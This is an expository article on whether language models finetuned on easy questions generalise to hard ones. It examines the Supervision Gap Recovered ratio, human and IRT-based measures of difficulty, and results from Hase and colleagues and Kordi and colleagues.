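# Whether pretraining lets language models generalise beyond the difficulty of their finetuning data

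## What is being asked, and what makes an item harder?

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run a huge corpus of text through the network and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts each next piece well. The result is a base model. Finetuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. In supervised finetuning (SFT), every example includes a correct answer for the model to reproduce.

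Easy-to-hard generalisation is a model's performance on hard test items after finetuning only on easy examples. A developer might finetune a model on third-grade science questions, then test it on college physics. If the physics score goes up, the developer may reasonably suspect that the gain comes mostly from pretraining, because the corpus contained plenty of college physics and the third-grade examples only helped the model use that knowledge. Studies disagree about how much easy examples help. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that easy examples often improve performance on hard questions nearly as much as hard examples do. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* that the benefit shrinks as the gap between training and test difficulty grows.

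Researchers use the word "finetuning" loosely here. Hase and colleagues apply it even to in-context learning, which puts worked examples in the model's prompt and leaves its weights unchanged, and to linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations while the model itself stays fixed. For a multiple-choice question, they ran the question through the model once with each answer option, multiplied the activations at the end of the text by the probe's learned weights to score that option, and picked the option with the highest score. They also used QLoRA, which alters the model's behaviour by training a small number of added weights while the original ones stay frozen in compressed form. All three methods take very little data, with eight or ten examples in a prompt and 160 for a probe or a QLoRA run.

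In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to write a good answer in advance, but the scorer must be able to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

### Three ranges of difficulty

"Easy-to-hard" describes the difficulty of the finetuning data relative to the test. Working out what pretraining contributes also requires knowing the difficulty of the pretraining data. Suppose a model finetuned on high-school problems improves on college problems. If its pretraining corpus was full of college textbooks, the test was harder than the finetuning data but well within the difficulty of what the model had already processed. The improvement would be much more surprising if the corpus stopped at high-school level, because the test would then be harder than both the finetuning and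 the pretraining data.

When a model's prior exposure is unknown, as it is for most models, it is difficult to tell whether a training method added an ability or brought out one that was already there. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for building a model from scratch in *LittleLearner*. Hase and colleagues acknowledge a sharper version of the problem in their own experiments, since they could not verify that their test questions were absent from the training data of the models they used.

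Researchers can fix the pretraining range in advance. Li and colleagues filtered a web corpus down to 88 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of US elementary-school material and trained a model with 5 billion weights on it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) use a cleaner design in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, defining a problem's difficulty as the number of operations in it. The base model sees 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL then uses 200,000 samples from one of four bands (7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations), and the test problems have 2 to 20 operations. Because difficulty is measured the same way in pretraining, later training and testing, "harder than anything in pretraining" has an exact meaning. Hardly any experiment on a commercial or downloadable model can define it so exactly.

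### Why hard labels are a problem

The question matters in practice because training on hard items requires correct answers to them, and these cost more and contain more mistakes than answers to easy items. Hase and colleagues gathered estimates published between 2021 and 2023. Experts score about 89.8% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and at most 72% on difficult questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On sufficiently specialised physics problems, people who hold or are working towards a doctorate can get as many as 40% wrong. Neither MMLU nor GPQA comes with a training set. The science and mathematics part of MMLU that Hase and colleagues used has 1,143 high-school questions and only 603 college ones.

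The extreme case is a question that nobody has answered, so no label exists. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving a model a good training signal when people struggle to judge its output. Much of this problem would go away if models trained on easy items, with cheap and reliable labels, also did well on hard ones. Experiments can only test this indirectly, because researchers need the answer to a hard item to score it. The "hard" items in every such experiment are therefore ones that people managed to label.

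### Scoring the transfer

Hase and colleagues measure easy-to-hard generalisation with a ratio, the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Each term is an accuracy on hard test items. "Easy" is the accuracy after training on easy data, and "Hard" is the accuracy after training on hard data. "Unsupervised" is the same model's zero-shot accuracy, with no examples and no finetuning. Say a model gets 50% of the hard items right zero-shot, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training. Easy training added 8 points and hard training added 10, so the SGR is 8/10, or 80%. An SGR of 100% means that easy data worked as well as hard data, and 0% means that easy data gave no improvement over the zero-shot baseline.

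The SGR is unstable when its denominator, the gain from hard training, is small. If hard training had lifted the model only from 50% to 51%, an easy-trained score of 50.5% would give an SGR of 50%, a score of 51.5% would give 150%, and a score of 49.5% would give −50%. On a test of 603 questions, half a point is three questions. That difference would have moved the SGR by 5 percentage points in the earlier example, but here it moves it by 50. If hard training lowers the score, the denominator is negative and the ratio has no sensible meaning.

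This is not a hypothetical worry. For Llama-2-70b, a 2023 model from Meta with 70 billion weights, prompted with worked examples, Hase and colleagues report these values on hard test items, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Test questions | How they rank difficulty | Hard test items | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grade level | 1,588 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| MMLU (science and maths) | High school or college | 603 | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
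| GSM8K (maths word problems) | Reasoning steps | 333 | 0.79 ± 0.60 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no trivia) | Reasoning steps | 427 | 0.72 ± 0.93 |

The ARC figure is reliable. The StrategyQA interval runs from below zero to above 1.6, so easy data could be useless or much better than hard data. Scoring the same models on test items of every difficulty narrowed the StrategyQA interval to 0.87 ± 0.32, but that measures something different.

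A model can also have a high SGR and still perform poorly. If it scores 20% zero-shot and 25% after either easy or hard training, its SGR is 100%, but it fails three quarters of the hard items. The SGR also includes gains from anything that easy and hard examples both teach, such as how to lay out an answer. On GSM8K as a whole, Llama-2-70b went from 4.8% zero-shot to 56.2% with eight worked examples in the prompt. Some of that gain may come from seeing the layout of a solution, which an easy example shows as well as a hard one, and the SGR alone can't distinguish this from an improvement in mathematics. Kordi and colleagues instead report the difference from zero-shot accuracy in percentage points, which avoids the SGR's unstable denominator but doesn't include a hard-trained score for comparison.

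Some experiments ask instead whether a model can reach a right answer at all, given many attempts. The usual score for this is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost always look incapable on a single try, but it has a 72% chance of at least one success in 128 tries. If it solves the problem only 0.1% of the time, that chance is still 12%. To estimate the chance of success in k tries more reliably, researchers often draw more than k samples and calculate how often a random k of them would include a correct one.

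This makes pass@k sensitive to weak ability, and the *Interplay* experiments use it that way. They class problems with 11 to 14 operations as the "edge" because the base model still has some success at pass@128, and problems with 15 to 20 as hard because its accuracy is near zero. But blind guessing on a four-option question gives a pass@10 of 94%, so pass@k with a large k is informative about ability only where a correct guess is improbable, as with a numerical answer or a program that has to run.

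### What people find hard

These scores mean little until someone decides which items are hard. Hase and colleagues start with human difficulty, because the problem they study is that people struggle to label hard items correctly. They use six human measures and one model-based measure. For most of these, they call the lower end easy and the upper end hard, and set the middle aside.

| Measure | Easy | Hard |
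|---|---|---|
| Education level | Grades 3–5 (ARC); high school (MMLU) | Grade 8 (ARC); college (MMLU) |
| Expert rating, 1 to 3 (ARC) | 1 | 3 |
| Cognitive skill, 1 to 5 (ARC) | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Reasoning steps | 1–2 (StrategyQA); 2–3 (GSM8K) | 4–5 (StrategyQA); 6–11 (GSM8K) |
| Question length in words | Shortest 30% | Longest 30% |
| Answer length in characters | Shortest 30% | Longest 30% |
| Minimum description length (from models) | Lowest 30% | Highest 30% |

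The cognitive-skill scale is Bloom's taxonomy, a classification from education research that rises from remembering through understanding, applying and analysing to evaluating. Under minimum description length, an item is hard if small models stay unsure of the right answer even after plenty of training. To measure this, Hase and colleagues trained four models with roughly 7 billion weights each on growing sets of examples (5, 20, 80, 340 and 900), recorded the probability each model gave to the correct answer of every item, and averaged the results. They wanted to imitate a future in which the supervisor is weaker than the model it supervises. For in-context learning, they took a shortcut and used the small models' confidence without any of this training.

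The measures correlate only weakly with one another, so a question that one ranks as hard is often not especially hard by another. Still, each seems to reflect some real kind of difficulty, because Llama-2-70b almost always scored lower on the items a measure ranked as harder.

School grade is probably the most intuitive of the human measures of difficulty, but a curriculum puts topics in the order children can learn them, and models need not follow that order. Li and colleagues found that their elementary-school model did better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by single-digit ones, although children learn single-digit division first because multi-digit division depends on it.

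In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) replace categories of this sort with a continuous score based on results rather than opinion. For three of their six datasets, the results come from people: the share of contestants who solved each problem in US mathematics competitions, submissions on the programming site Codeforces, and attempts at chess puzzles on Lichess. Where people's skill changes over time, as in chess and programming, they use Glicko-2, a rating system from competitive games. It treats every attempt as a match between a person and a problem, so a problem that strong players fail to solve gets a high rating. They then rescale all the scores to run from 0 to 1. A question about how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes gets 0.134, while one about the greatest number of distinct integers in a 16-by-16 table, with at most four in any row or column, gets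 0.784.

### What models find hard

The other approach is to let models sit the exam. Item response theory (IRT), which testing agencies have long used for exams such as the SAT, estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

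A model with ability 1 has a 50% chance of answering an item of difficulty 1 correctly, because the difference is zero and the formula gives 1/(1 + 1). On an item of difficulty −1, the difference is 2 and the chance is 1/(1 + 0.135), or about 88%. On an item of difficulty 3, it is 1/(1 + 7.39), or about 12%. A weaker model, with ability −1, would have chances of about 12%, 50% and 2% on the same three items. In practice, researchers don't know the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so they estimate both by searching for the values that best explain a large table of right and wrong answers.

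Kordi and colleagues took their table from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site with item-by-item results, and used between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each dataset. They ranked each dataset's items by Rasch difficulty and split them into ten equal bins, from bin 0 (easiest) to bin 9 (hardest). Refitting with a random quarter, half or three quarters of the models gave nearly the same ranking, with rank correlations of at least 0.998. Newer Qwen3 models, which were not used in the fit, also did worse with each harder bin.

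Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that an item's difficulty should depend on which models fail it as well as how many, since an item that strong models fail is harder than one that only weak models fail. This argument for using IRT instead of counting failures is weaker than it looks for the Rasch model. When every model has answered every item, the Rasch model uses only the number of correct answers to an item to estimate its difficulty, so Rasch difficulty and failure rate put the items in the same order. The Rasch model does add the spacing between items, and a fair comparison when different models answered different questions. Kordi and colleagues' bins depend only on order, so wherever their table for a dataset is complete, the bins should be very nearly what a simple count of failures would have given.

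Richer versions of IRT exist. Ding and colleagues add a guessing term c, which changes the formula to

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

With four answer options and c = 0.25, the 12% chance from the example above becomes 34%. Kordi and colleagues tried this adjustment for guessing but went back to the simple formula. The adjusted fit attributed correct answers to some easy questions to guessing, and so rated those questions as hard. A version with still more parameters put questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale.

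IRT difficulty is relative to the models and items used to fit it. Kordi and colleagues fitted each dataset separately, so bin 9 of a school-science test and bin 9 of a competition-mathematics test have the same rank but not necessarily the same difficulty. Bins with equal numbers of items may also be unevenly spaced in difficulty. Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks and found that in many of them, items cluster in some parts of the difficulty range and are nearly absent from others. In AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics exam, the five widest gaps between neighbouring items make up half of the difficulty range. Adjacent bins may therefore be almost equally hard where items cluster, but differ greatly in difficulty across a gap.

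### How well the rankings agree

If people and models found the same items hard, the choice of measure would hardly matter. Kordi and colleagues checked this with Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. These are some of their correlations with IRT difficulty:

| Dataset | Human measure | Correlation |
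|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | Question length | 0.42 |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Answer length | −0.13 |
| GPQA-Extended | Answer length | −0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | Answer length | −0.28 |

Most of the remaining pairs, including grade level, have correlations that are close to zero or weakly positive. The 0.56 is somewhat doubtful because Kordi and colleagues say in their appendix that answer length is negatively correlated throughout.

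Individual items show the mismatch. A third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was in bin 9, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, two large models from 2024, both got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river was in bin 0.

These correlations may be weak partly because of the choice of items. Kordi and colleagues took all their MATH problems from Level 5, the hardest of the dataset's five levels, and correlations tend to shrink when the range of difficulty is narrow. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports better agreement across all five levels. In its 500-problem sample of MATH, the median difficulty for models generally rises from Level 1 to Level 5, with exceptions in geometry and intermediate algebra and a wide spread among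 the hardest problems. Human labels therefore seem to separate very easy mathematics problems from very hard ones, but to do much worse at ordering problems that are all hard.

Ding and colleagues report apparently far closer agreement. They showed 50 people pairs of questions, asked which was harder, and took the majority view of five people on each pair. Difficulty scores from leaderboard models matched that view on 94% of GSM8K pairs, 74% of ARC pairs and 73% of pairs from Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. These figures overstate the agreement, because they had searched for the subset of leaderboard models whose ranking came closest to the human one, and used only pairs where models got one question right clearly more often than the other.

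Studies outside mathematics and school science also find that items harder for people tend to be harder for models, though the link is usually weak. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares children with models that take both images and text. Within a task, the correlations between item difficulty for children and for models were mostly positive but small. Children were better at mentally rotating flat shapes than solid ones, while the reverse was true for the models. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which none of the three human judgments was correct.

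Difficulty can be estimated from a model's activations or by asking the model, as well as from its errors. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models and predicted the human difficulty of competition problems from the activations with a correlation of about 0.88. The probes were much worse at predicting difficulty scores derived from models' results. It seems that a model can encode how hard people find a problem while its own mistakes follow some other pattern. When Ding and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate pairs of questions, its ratings agreed with the IRT order only 62% of the time on ARC and 60% on Winogrande, where chance is 50%.

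The right ranking depends on its purpose. Human difficulty suits questions about the cost of labels, since people produce them, while a ranking that comes from models is better for measuring how far a model's ability extends. Kordi and colleagues argue that human rankings make transfer look easier than it is, because a "hard" set chosen by humans still contains many items that are easy for models. That is a fair point, but their own ranking can make transfer look harder than it is, because the items that most models fail will include ambiguous and mislabelled questions, on which better training doesn't help. They checked for this and found the effect minor, with five mislabelled questions making up less than 4% of the hardest bin in GSM8K.

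### Rarer knowledge and longer chains

In all of these rankings, a single difficulty score hides why an item is hard. The item may require a fact that few people know, or it may require many steps, each of which may be simple. Ding and colleagues told the people ranking their questions that a difficult GSM8K question involves complex computations, while a difficult ARC question calls for more advanced knowledge. Participants found the ARC pairs much harder to rank.

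One GPQA question asks for the distinctive feature of high-power impulse magnetron sputtering, a thin-film deposition technique. The question is labelled "post-graduate", and most people could only guess the answer, yet Kordi and colleagues' ranking puts it in bin 0, the easiest. Few people know the answer, but it presumably appears often enough in technical text for a model to learn it. By contrast, a GSM8K question about stickers requires no knowledge beyond arithmetic. Seth gives half of his stickers to Luis, who uses half of those and gives the rest to Kris, who keeps 9 and passes on the last 7. Finding how many Seth had at the start requires working backwards through every transfer, and the question ranks among the hardest tenth of GSM8K for the leaderboard models in Ding and colleagues' fit.

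Problems with more steps are harder to get right, even when no single step is harder. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will correctly finish a two-step problem 90% of the time, an eight-step problem 66% of the time and a twenty-step problem 36% of the time. There is also evidence that combining steps is a separate skill. *Composition Collapse* (2026) concludes that stable knowledge of separate facts does not guarantee that a model can reason by combining them.

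Of the measures described earlier, grade level and the move from high school to college mostly track knowledge, at least in science. The number of steps in a GSM8K solution and the operation counts in the *Interplay* experiments track the length of the reasoning. StrategyQA mixes the two, since its step count is the number of separate facts that an answer requires, and any of those facts may be obscure. Li and colleagues test the two separately, using science questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* for facts and mathematics problems written to match school standards for reasoning.

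What a successful transfer can prove depends on whether the harder items require more knowledge or more steps. If training on ten third-grade science questions improves a model's answers to college chemistry questions, and the model is not just guessing better, the chemistry must have come from pretraining, because the ten questions do not contain it. But a model could in principle assemble a longer calculation from operations it can already carry out one at a time. Success on long problems after training on short ones therefore does not show whether the pretraining data contained long solutions or only the individual steps.

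## How well do models finetuned on easy questions answer hard ones?

Hase and colleagues tested both kinds of difficulty, using ARC and MMLU mostly for knowledge and StrategyQA and GSM8K for longer reasoning. For each dataset, they trained Llama-2-70b on either easy items or the same number of hard ones, then compared its accuracy on held-out hard items. They used the base model for their main results and ran each experiment five times, each with a different random sample of training items.

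Hase and colleagues stopped at eight or ten worked examples per prompt because longer prompts added little. For StrategyQA and GSM8K, the examples included human-written reasoning, and the model wrote out its own reasoning before answering (chain of thought). They would have preferred more than 160 items for the probes and QLoRA runs, but a larger hard training set would have left too few college questions for the MMLU test. A QLoRA run of this size is very light finetuning, with about 12 updates to the added weights.

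In a 2024 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Hase explained why the baseline is the model's own zero-shot score rather than a person's. Pretrained models sometimes do better than laypeople without any examples, so with a layperson's score as the baseline, we would credit training on easy questions for things the model could already do.

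### The accuracies behind the ratio

The headline result is an SGR of 70% to 100%. These are the accuracies behind it on hard test items, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Test questions | Easy → hard | Zero-shot | Easy examples | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3–5 → grade 8 | 83.1% | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| MMLU | High school → college | 48.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts → 4–5 facts | 60.9% | 66.2% | 68.3% |
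| GSM8K | 2–3 steps → 6–11 steps | about 6% | 23.7% | 28.2% |

The ARC row is from Hase's talk *Controlling and Editing Knowledge in Large Language Models*, and the GSM8K baseline is an estimate calculated from the SGR.

On ARC and MMLU, easy examples improved Llama-2-70b's accuracy almost as much as hard ones did, but both gains were small. The model already got 83% of the eighth-grade science questions right with no examples. Hard examples added 6.8 points and easy ones 6.6, a difference of about three questions in 1,588. On the college questions, hard examples added 5.3 points, or about 32 questions in 603, and easy examples added one fewer. The model still got 46% of the college questions wrong with either kind of example.

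GSM8K had far more room for improvement. Easy examples added about 18 points, most of the roughly 22 that hard examples added, even though none of the easy solutions had more than three steps. In one case, the model correctly calculated a man's yearly bill for a driving service by multiplying trips by miles by price and then adding twelve monthly bonuses. But the model still failed more than 70% of the long problems, whether the prompt contained easy or hard examples.

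One college computer science question shows how small the changes can be. It lists six assignment statements, such as A := B + C, and asks for the fewest time units in which parallel processors could run them without changing the result. The answer is 3. Zero-shot, Llama-2-70b gave "1" a probability of 32.3% and "3" only 22.2%. With four high-school computer science examples in the prompt, "3" came first with 27.1%, just ahead of "2" with 26.7%. That counts as a correct answer, but the model's probabilities were close to evenly split among the four options both times.

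Hase and colleagues describe the results as statistically significant, but they tested only whether each SGR differs from zero, that is, whether easy examples help at all. The StrategyQA result misses the usual significance threshold even on that test (p = 0.079). Showing that easy examples work as well as hard ones would require a narrow confidence interval around 100%, and only ARC comes close.

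The range also covers only the six main comparisons, and some of the paper's other results fall below it. When questions are ranked by length and the model is tested on the longest 30%, the accuracies in the appendix imply an SGR of 67% on ARC, 69% on MMLU and 43% on StrategyQA. On StrategyQA, the model's accuracy was 60.7% zero-shot, 64.2% with short questions in the prompt and 68.8% with long ones.

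### Is hard training really the ceiling?

The SGR treats the score after hard training as the best a model could reach, which is not always true. On GSM8K, prompts with hard examples scored higher on hard problems, but prompts with easy examples scored higher on easy problems, by 68.3% to 62.3%. Across problems of all levels, the two prompts scored within half a point of each other, at 45% to 46%. Hase and colleagues mention this when they discuss the weaker GSM8K result. The point is fair for the dataset as a whole, but it doesn't narrow the gap on hard problems, which is the gap that matters when nobody can label them.

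With eight examples drawn from every level, the same model got 56.2% on GSM8K as a whole, about ten points more than with all-easy or all-hard examples. Unless the runs differed in some other way, a mixed prompt is better than an all-hard one, and an SGR measured against all-hard prompts somewhat overstates how well easy data works.

On StrategyQA without chain of thought, Llama-2-70b got 60.9% of the hard questions right zero-shot, 67.5% with easy examples and 61.0% with hard ones. Because hard examples raised accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, the SGR would be a meaningless 6,600%.

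### Larger models and wider gaps

To see whether easy data become less effective as models grow, Hase and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment with all three sizes of Llama-2. These are the accuracies on college questions:

| Model | Zero-shot | High-school examples | College examples | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 31.2% | 35.8% | 35.4% | 109% |
| Llama-2-13b | 38.0% | 39.2% | 39.6% | 75% |
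| Llama-2-70b | 48.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% | 97% |

The SGR varies irregularly, but the two kinds of example never differ by more than 0.4 points, or about two questions. Hase and colleagues conclude that easy supervision remains effective as models get larger, and the table is consistent with that over this range. Still, three sizes of one model family are weak evidence for a trend, and the largest of them dates from 2023.

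On these questions, differences between the pretrained models affected scores far more than the choice of examples did. Zero-shot scores rose 17 points from the 7-billion-weight model to the 70-billion-weight model, while the best examples added about 5. Llama-2-13b with college examples did much worse than Llama-2-70b with none.

Results for other models were broadly similar. Mistral's open model Mixtral-8x7B had an SGR of about 79% on StrategyQA. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen-72B rose from 55.7% to 85% with either kind of example, and Hase and colleagues suspect that the model had already been trained on that dataset.

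They also widened the gap by keeping the college test and making the examples easier:

| Examples in the prompt | Llama-2-70b | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 48.6% |
| Third grade | 51.3% | 52.8% |
| Eighth grade | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| High school | 53.5% | 55.3% |
| College | 53.6% | 55.2% |

For Llama-2-70b, the SGR is 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones, but this gap reflects a difference of only 0.9 points of accuracy, or about five questions. Mixtral's accuracy fell by a similar amount. For the other two models compared, Qwen-72B and Meta's chat-finetuned version of Llama-2-70b, accuracy with third-grade examples was within a point of accuracy with college ones. The decline is probably real, since accuracy falls for all four models, but these data can't establish its size.

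Factors other than difficulty may also explain part of the drop. The third- and eighth-grade questions come from ARC, which is all science, while the high-school and college questions come from MMLU and include mathematics and computer science. Going from high school to eighth grade therefore changes the subject matter and source of the questions as well as their level. The step from eighth to third grade isolates the effect of difficulty better because it stays within ARC.

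Hase (2024), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a summary for the Allen Institute for AI, writes that models trained on third-grade questions do almost as well on college questions as models trained on college questions. The full study opens with the same comparison, in which Mixtral scored 52.8% after third-grade training and 55.2% after college training. The first score is 96% of the second, but Mixtral scored 48.6% with no examples. The effect of training is the improvement over that baseline, and third-grade examples gave only 64% of the improvement that college examples gave.

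### Probes, QLoRA and the zero-shot objection

The near-perfect figures for MMLU apply to worked examples in a prompt. The other two methods give a less flattering picture for Llama-2-70b on hard items:

| Test questions | Worked examples | Linear probe | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, by grade | 97% | 110% | 114% |
| MMLU | 98% | 69% | 74% |
| StrategyQA | 72% | 61% | 69% |
| GSM8K | 80% | not possible | 50% |

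(These SGRs can differ by a point from the resampled estimates given earlier. A probe picks among answer options, and GSM8K has none.)

The clearest exception to the headline range is QLoRA on GSM8K, where training on short solutions brought only 50% of the improvement that training on long ones did. This matters more than a single result normally would, because QLoRA is the closest of the three methods to ordinary finetuning and GSM8K is the dataset on which the model had the most to gain. In the AXRP interview, Hase said the gap between easy and hard supervision grows on longer reasoning problems and when the supervision is very far from the test.

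The MMLU figures are less reliable, because probes and QLoRA barely improved on zero-shot prompting there. Llama-2-70b got about 51% zero-shot on the combined high-school and college questions. Training on 160 questions from both levels raised this to 53.0% with a probe and 52.8% with QLoRA, while putting ten examples in the prompt raised it to 56.8%. Since training data that matched the test questions well added only about two points, somewhat worse data can easily add nothing.

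Easy examples in a prompt beat zero-shot prompting in every comparison that Hase and colleagues report. This matters because if zero-shot prompting does as well as easy training, the easy data have contributed nothing, however well they compare with hard data, which would be an objection to the whole study. One version of the objection rests on a misreading of the SGR of 109% for Llama-2-7b. The figure means that high-school examples did slightly better than college ones, not that the untrained model won by 9%. Both sets of examples beat zero-shot by more than four points.

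The objection is stronger for probes and QLoRA. When trained on third-grade data with either method, the model appears to score lower on college questions than it does zero-shot. This is partly a weakness of the methods, though, since training on harder data didn't help much either.

So the objection counts against the practical claim that finetuning on easy data is always worth doing, but much less against the idea that pretraining supplies the ability to answer hard questions. If anything, a high zero-shot score supports that idea, since the model had that much ability before any finetuning.

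### When hard labels cost more or contain more mistakes

All of these comparisons use equal numbers of easy and hard items, all correctly labelled. A developer with a fixed budget could rarely choose between two such datasets. Hase and colleagues therefore ran two further experiments with linear probes on Llama-2-70b, one to account for the cost of labels and one to account for errors in them.

In the cost experiment, a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, so 40 easy items cost the same as 20 hard ones. The experiment compared probes trained on easy and hard sets of equal cost, with 10 to 320 items per set, and always tested them on hard items. Easy data gave better results on MMLU and on ARC when difficulty was ranked by grade or by expert rating. Hard data eventually matched or beat easy data on ARC ranked by cognitive skill and on StrategyQA ranked by number of facts.

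A likely reason for the exceptions is that having twice as many easy items helps less as the budget grows, while any advantage of a hard item over an easy one remains. Going from 10 items to 20 can help a probe a lot, but going from 160 to 320 usually helps less. The experiment stops at 320 items, so it provides little evidence about finetuning sets with thousands.

Hase told AXRP that the team never found a point where adding easy data lowered accuracy on hard items. Longer prompts and larger probe training sets usually raised that accuracy, and the team didn't need to stop training early to preserve it. This is encouraging for anyone who plans to buy many easy labels. If the model had been learning a shortcut that works only on easy items, more training on them should eventually have made its hard answers worse.

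The assumption that hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones is a guess. Hase and colleagues chose this ratio because their part of MMLU has nearly twice as many high-school questions as college ones. But those numbers depend on how many questions of each kind MMLU's compilers happened to find, so they don't measure the cost of labelling. If a specialist's label costs ten times as much as a teacher's, the case for easy data is much stronger than in this experiment.

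In the second experiment, easy and hard labels cost the same, but hard labels are wrong twice as often. On MMLU, easy data became the better choice only once 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong.

It is less clear how often real labels reach those error rates. Hase and colleagues point to expert scores on MMLU and GPQA, which would mean error rates of about 10% and at least 28%. But those scores come from people sitting an exam, while a team labelling a training set can look things up, compare answers and throw out disputed items, so its labels should be more accurate. However, swapping labels at a fixed rate doesn't imitate a misconception that many experts share. A model could learn such a misconception as if it were a fact, which would make hard labels more harmful than the experiment suggests.

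### Earlier results that favoured hard examples

According to Hase and colleagues, two earlier studies found that harder examples work better. Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) finetuned BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018, on common-sense reasoning tasks. It did worse after training on easy data than on hard data. Fu and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3 models with worked examples from StrategyQA and GSM8K, and got better results from examples with more reasoning steps than from simple ones.

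The conflict with Fu and colleagues is smaller than it looks. On hard items from the same two datasets, Llama-2-70b also did better with examples that had more steps, by 2.1 points on StrategyQA and 4.5 on GSM8K. The studies differ mainly in what they compare. Fu and colleagues compared simple examples with complex ones and found that complex ones did better, whereas Hase and colleagues compared both with no examples and found that simple ones achieved most of the gain. A developer who already has good multi-step examples would benefit from using them. One who has only simple examples would lose roughly a fifth to a quarter of the improvement, going by the Llama-2-70b results.

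Swayamdipta and colleagues ranked items by how hard they were for a model during training, which is similar to the minimum description length measure. Most of Hase and colleagues' own results with that measure also favour hard examples. On the ARC items that were hardest for small models, hard examples led to scores 2.1 to 2.7 points higher than easy ones, depending on how they calculated the measure. On MMLU, easy examples did better, with 48.1% compared with 46.6% for hard ones.

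On StrategyQA, Llama-2-70b scored 26.9% zero-shot, 66.6% with easy examples and 83.6% with hard ones. The questions are yes/no, so 26.9% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. One possible explanation is that the small models used for the ranking leaned towards one answer, which would make the "hard" set mostly questions with the other answer. A prompt of hard examples could then push Llama-2-70b towards that answer without improving its reasoning. Similarly, Hase and colleagues left out a ranking of StrategyQA by answer length because it would only have separated "no" from "yes".

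The amount of pretraining may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Hase and colleagues suggest that older work on training order, and on combining known skills in new ways, gave less encouraging results because its models had learned much less in pretraining than Llama-2-70b. The same could be true of BERT. But the BERT and Llama-2-70b experiments differ in model size, model design, tasks and training method as well as pretraining data, so comparing them can't show which difference was responsible.

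## Why do other studies find that the gain fades with the difficulty gap?

The main evidence against broad transfer comes from Kordi and colleagues. They published their study in November 2025 and presented it at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. Using the ten bins of Rasch difficulty described earlier, they finetuned a model on one bin at a time and tested it on the other nine. They did this on six benchmarks with seven models, which were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights and Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion. All seven were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had already finetuned them to follow requests.

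Each run updated all of the model's weights and went through the bin five times. The model trained only on the answers, with the questions as context. Final training accuracy averaged 84%, so the models learned much of what was in their bins.

### Reading the grid

The results for each model and benchmark form a ten-by-ten heatmap, with training bins as rows and test bins as columns. Each cell holds the accuracy after finetuning minus the zero-shot accuracy on the same test bin. A value of +4 in row 0, column 3 would mean that training on the easiest tenth of the questions raised accuracy on bin 3 by 4 points. The 45 cells to the right of the diagonal measure easy-to-hard generalisation, and the 45 to the left measure hard-to-easy generalisation. The diagonal is blank because the training and test questions would be the same.

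Kordi and colleagues report that gains cluster where the training and test bins are close in difficulty and shrink as the gap widens. At wide enough gaps, accuracy drops below the zero-shot baseline, whether the training data is easier or harder than the test data. The gains therefore roughly form a band along the diagonal, as they would if training helped only with questions of similar difficulty. If easy data worked as well as hard data, the values in each column would be about the same whichever bin the model had trained on.

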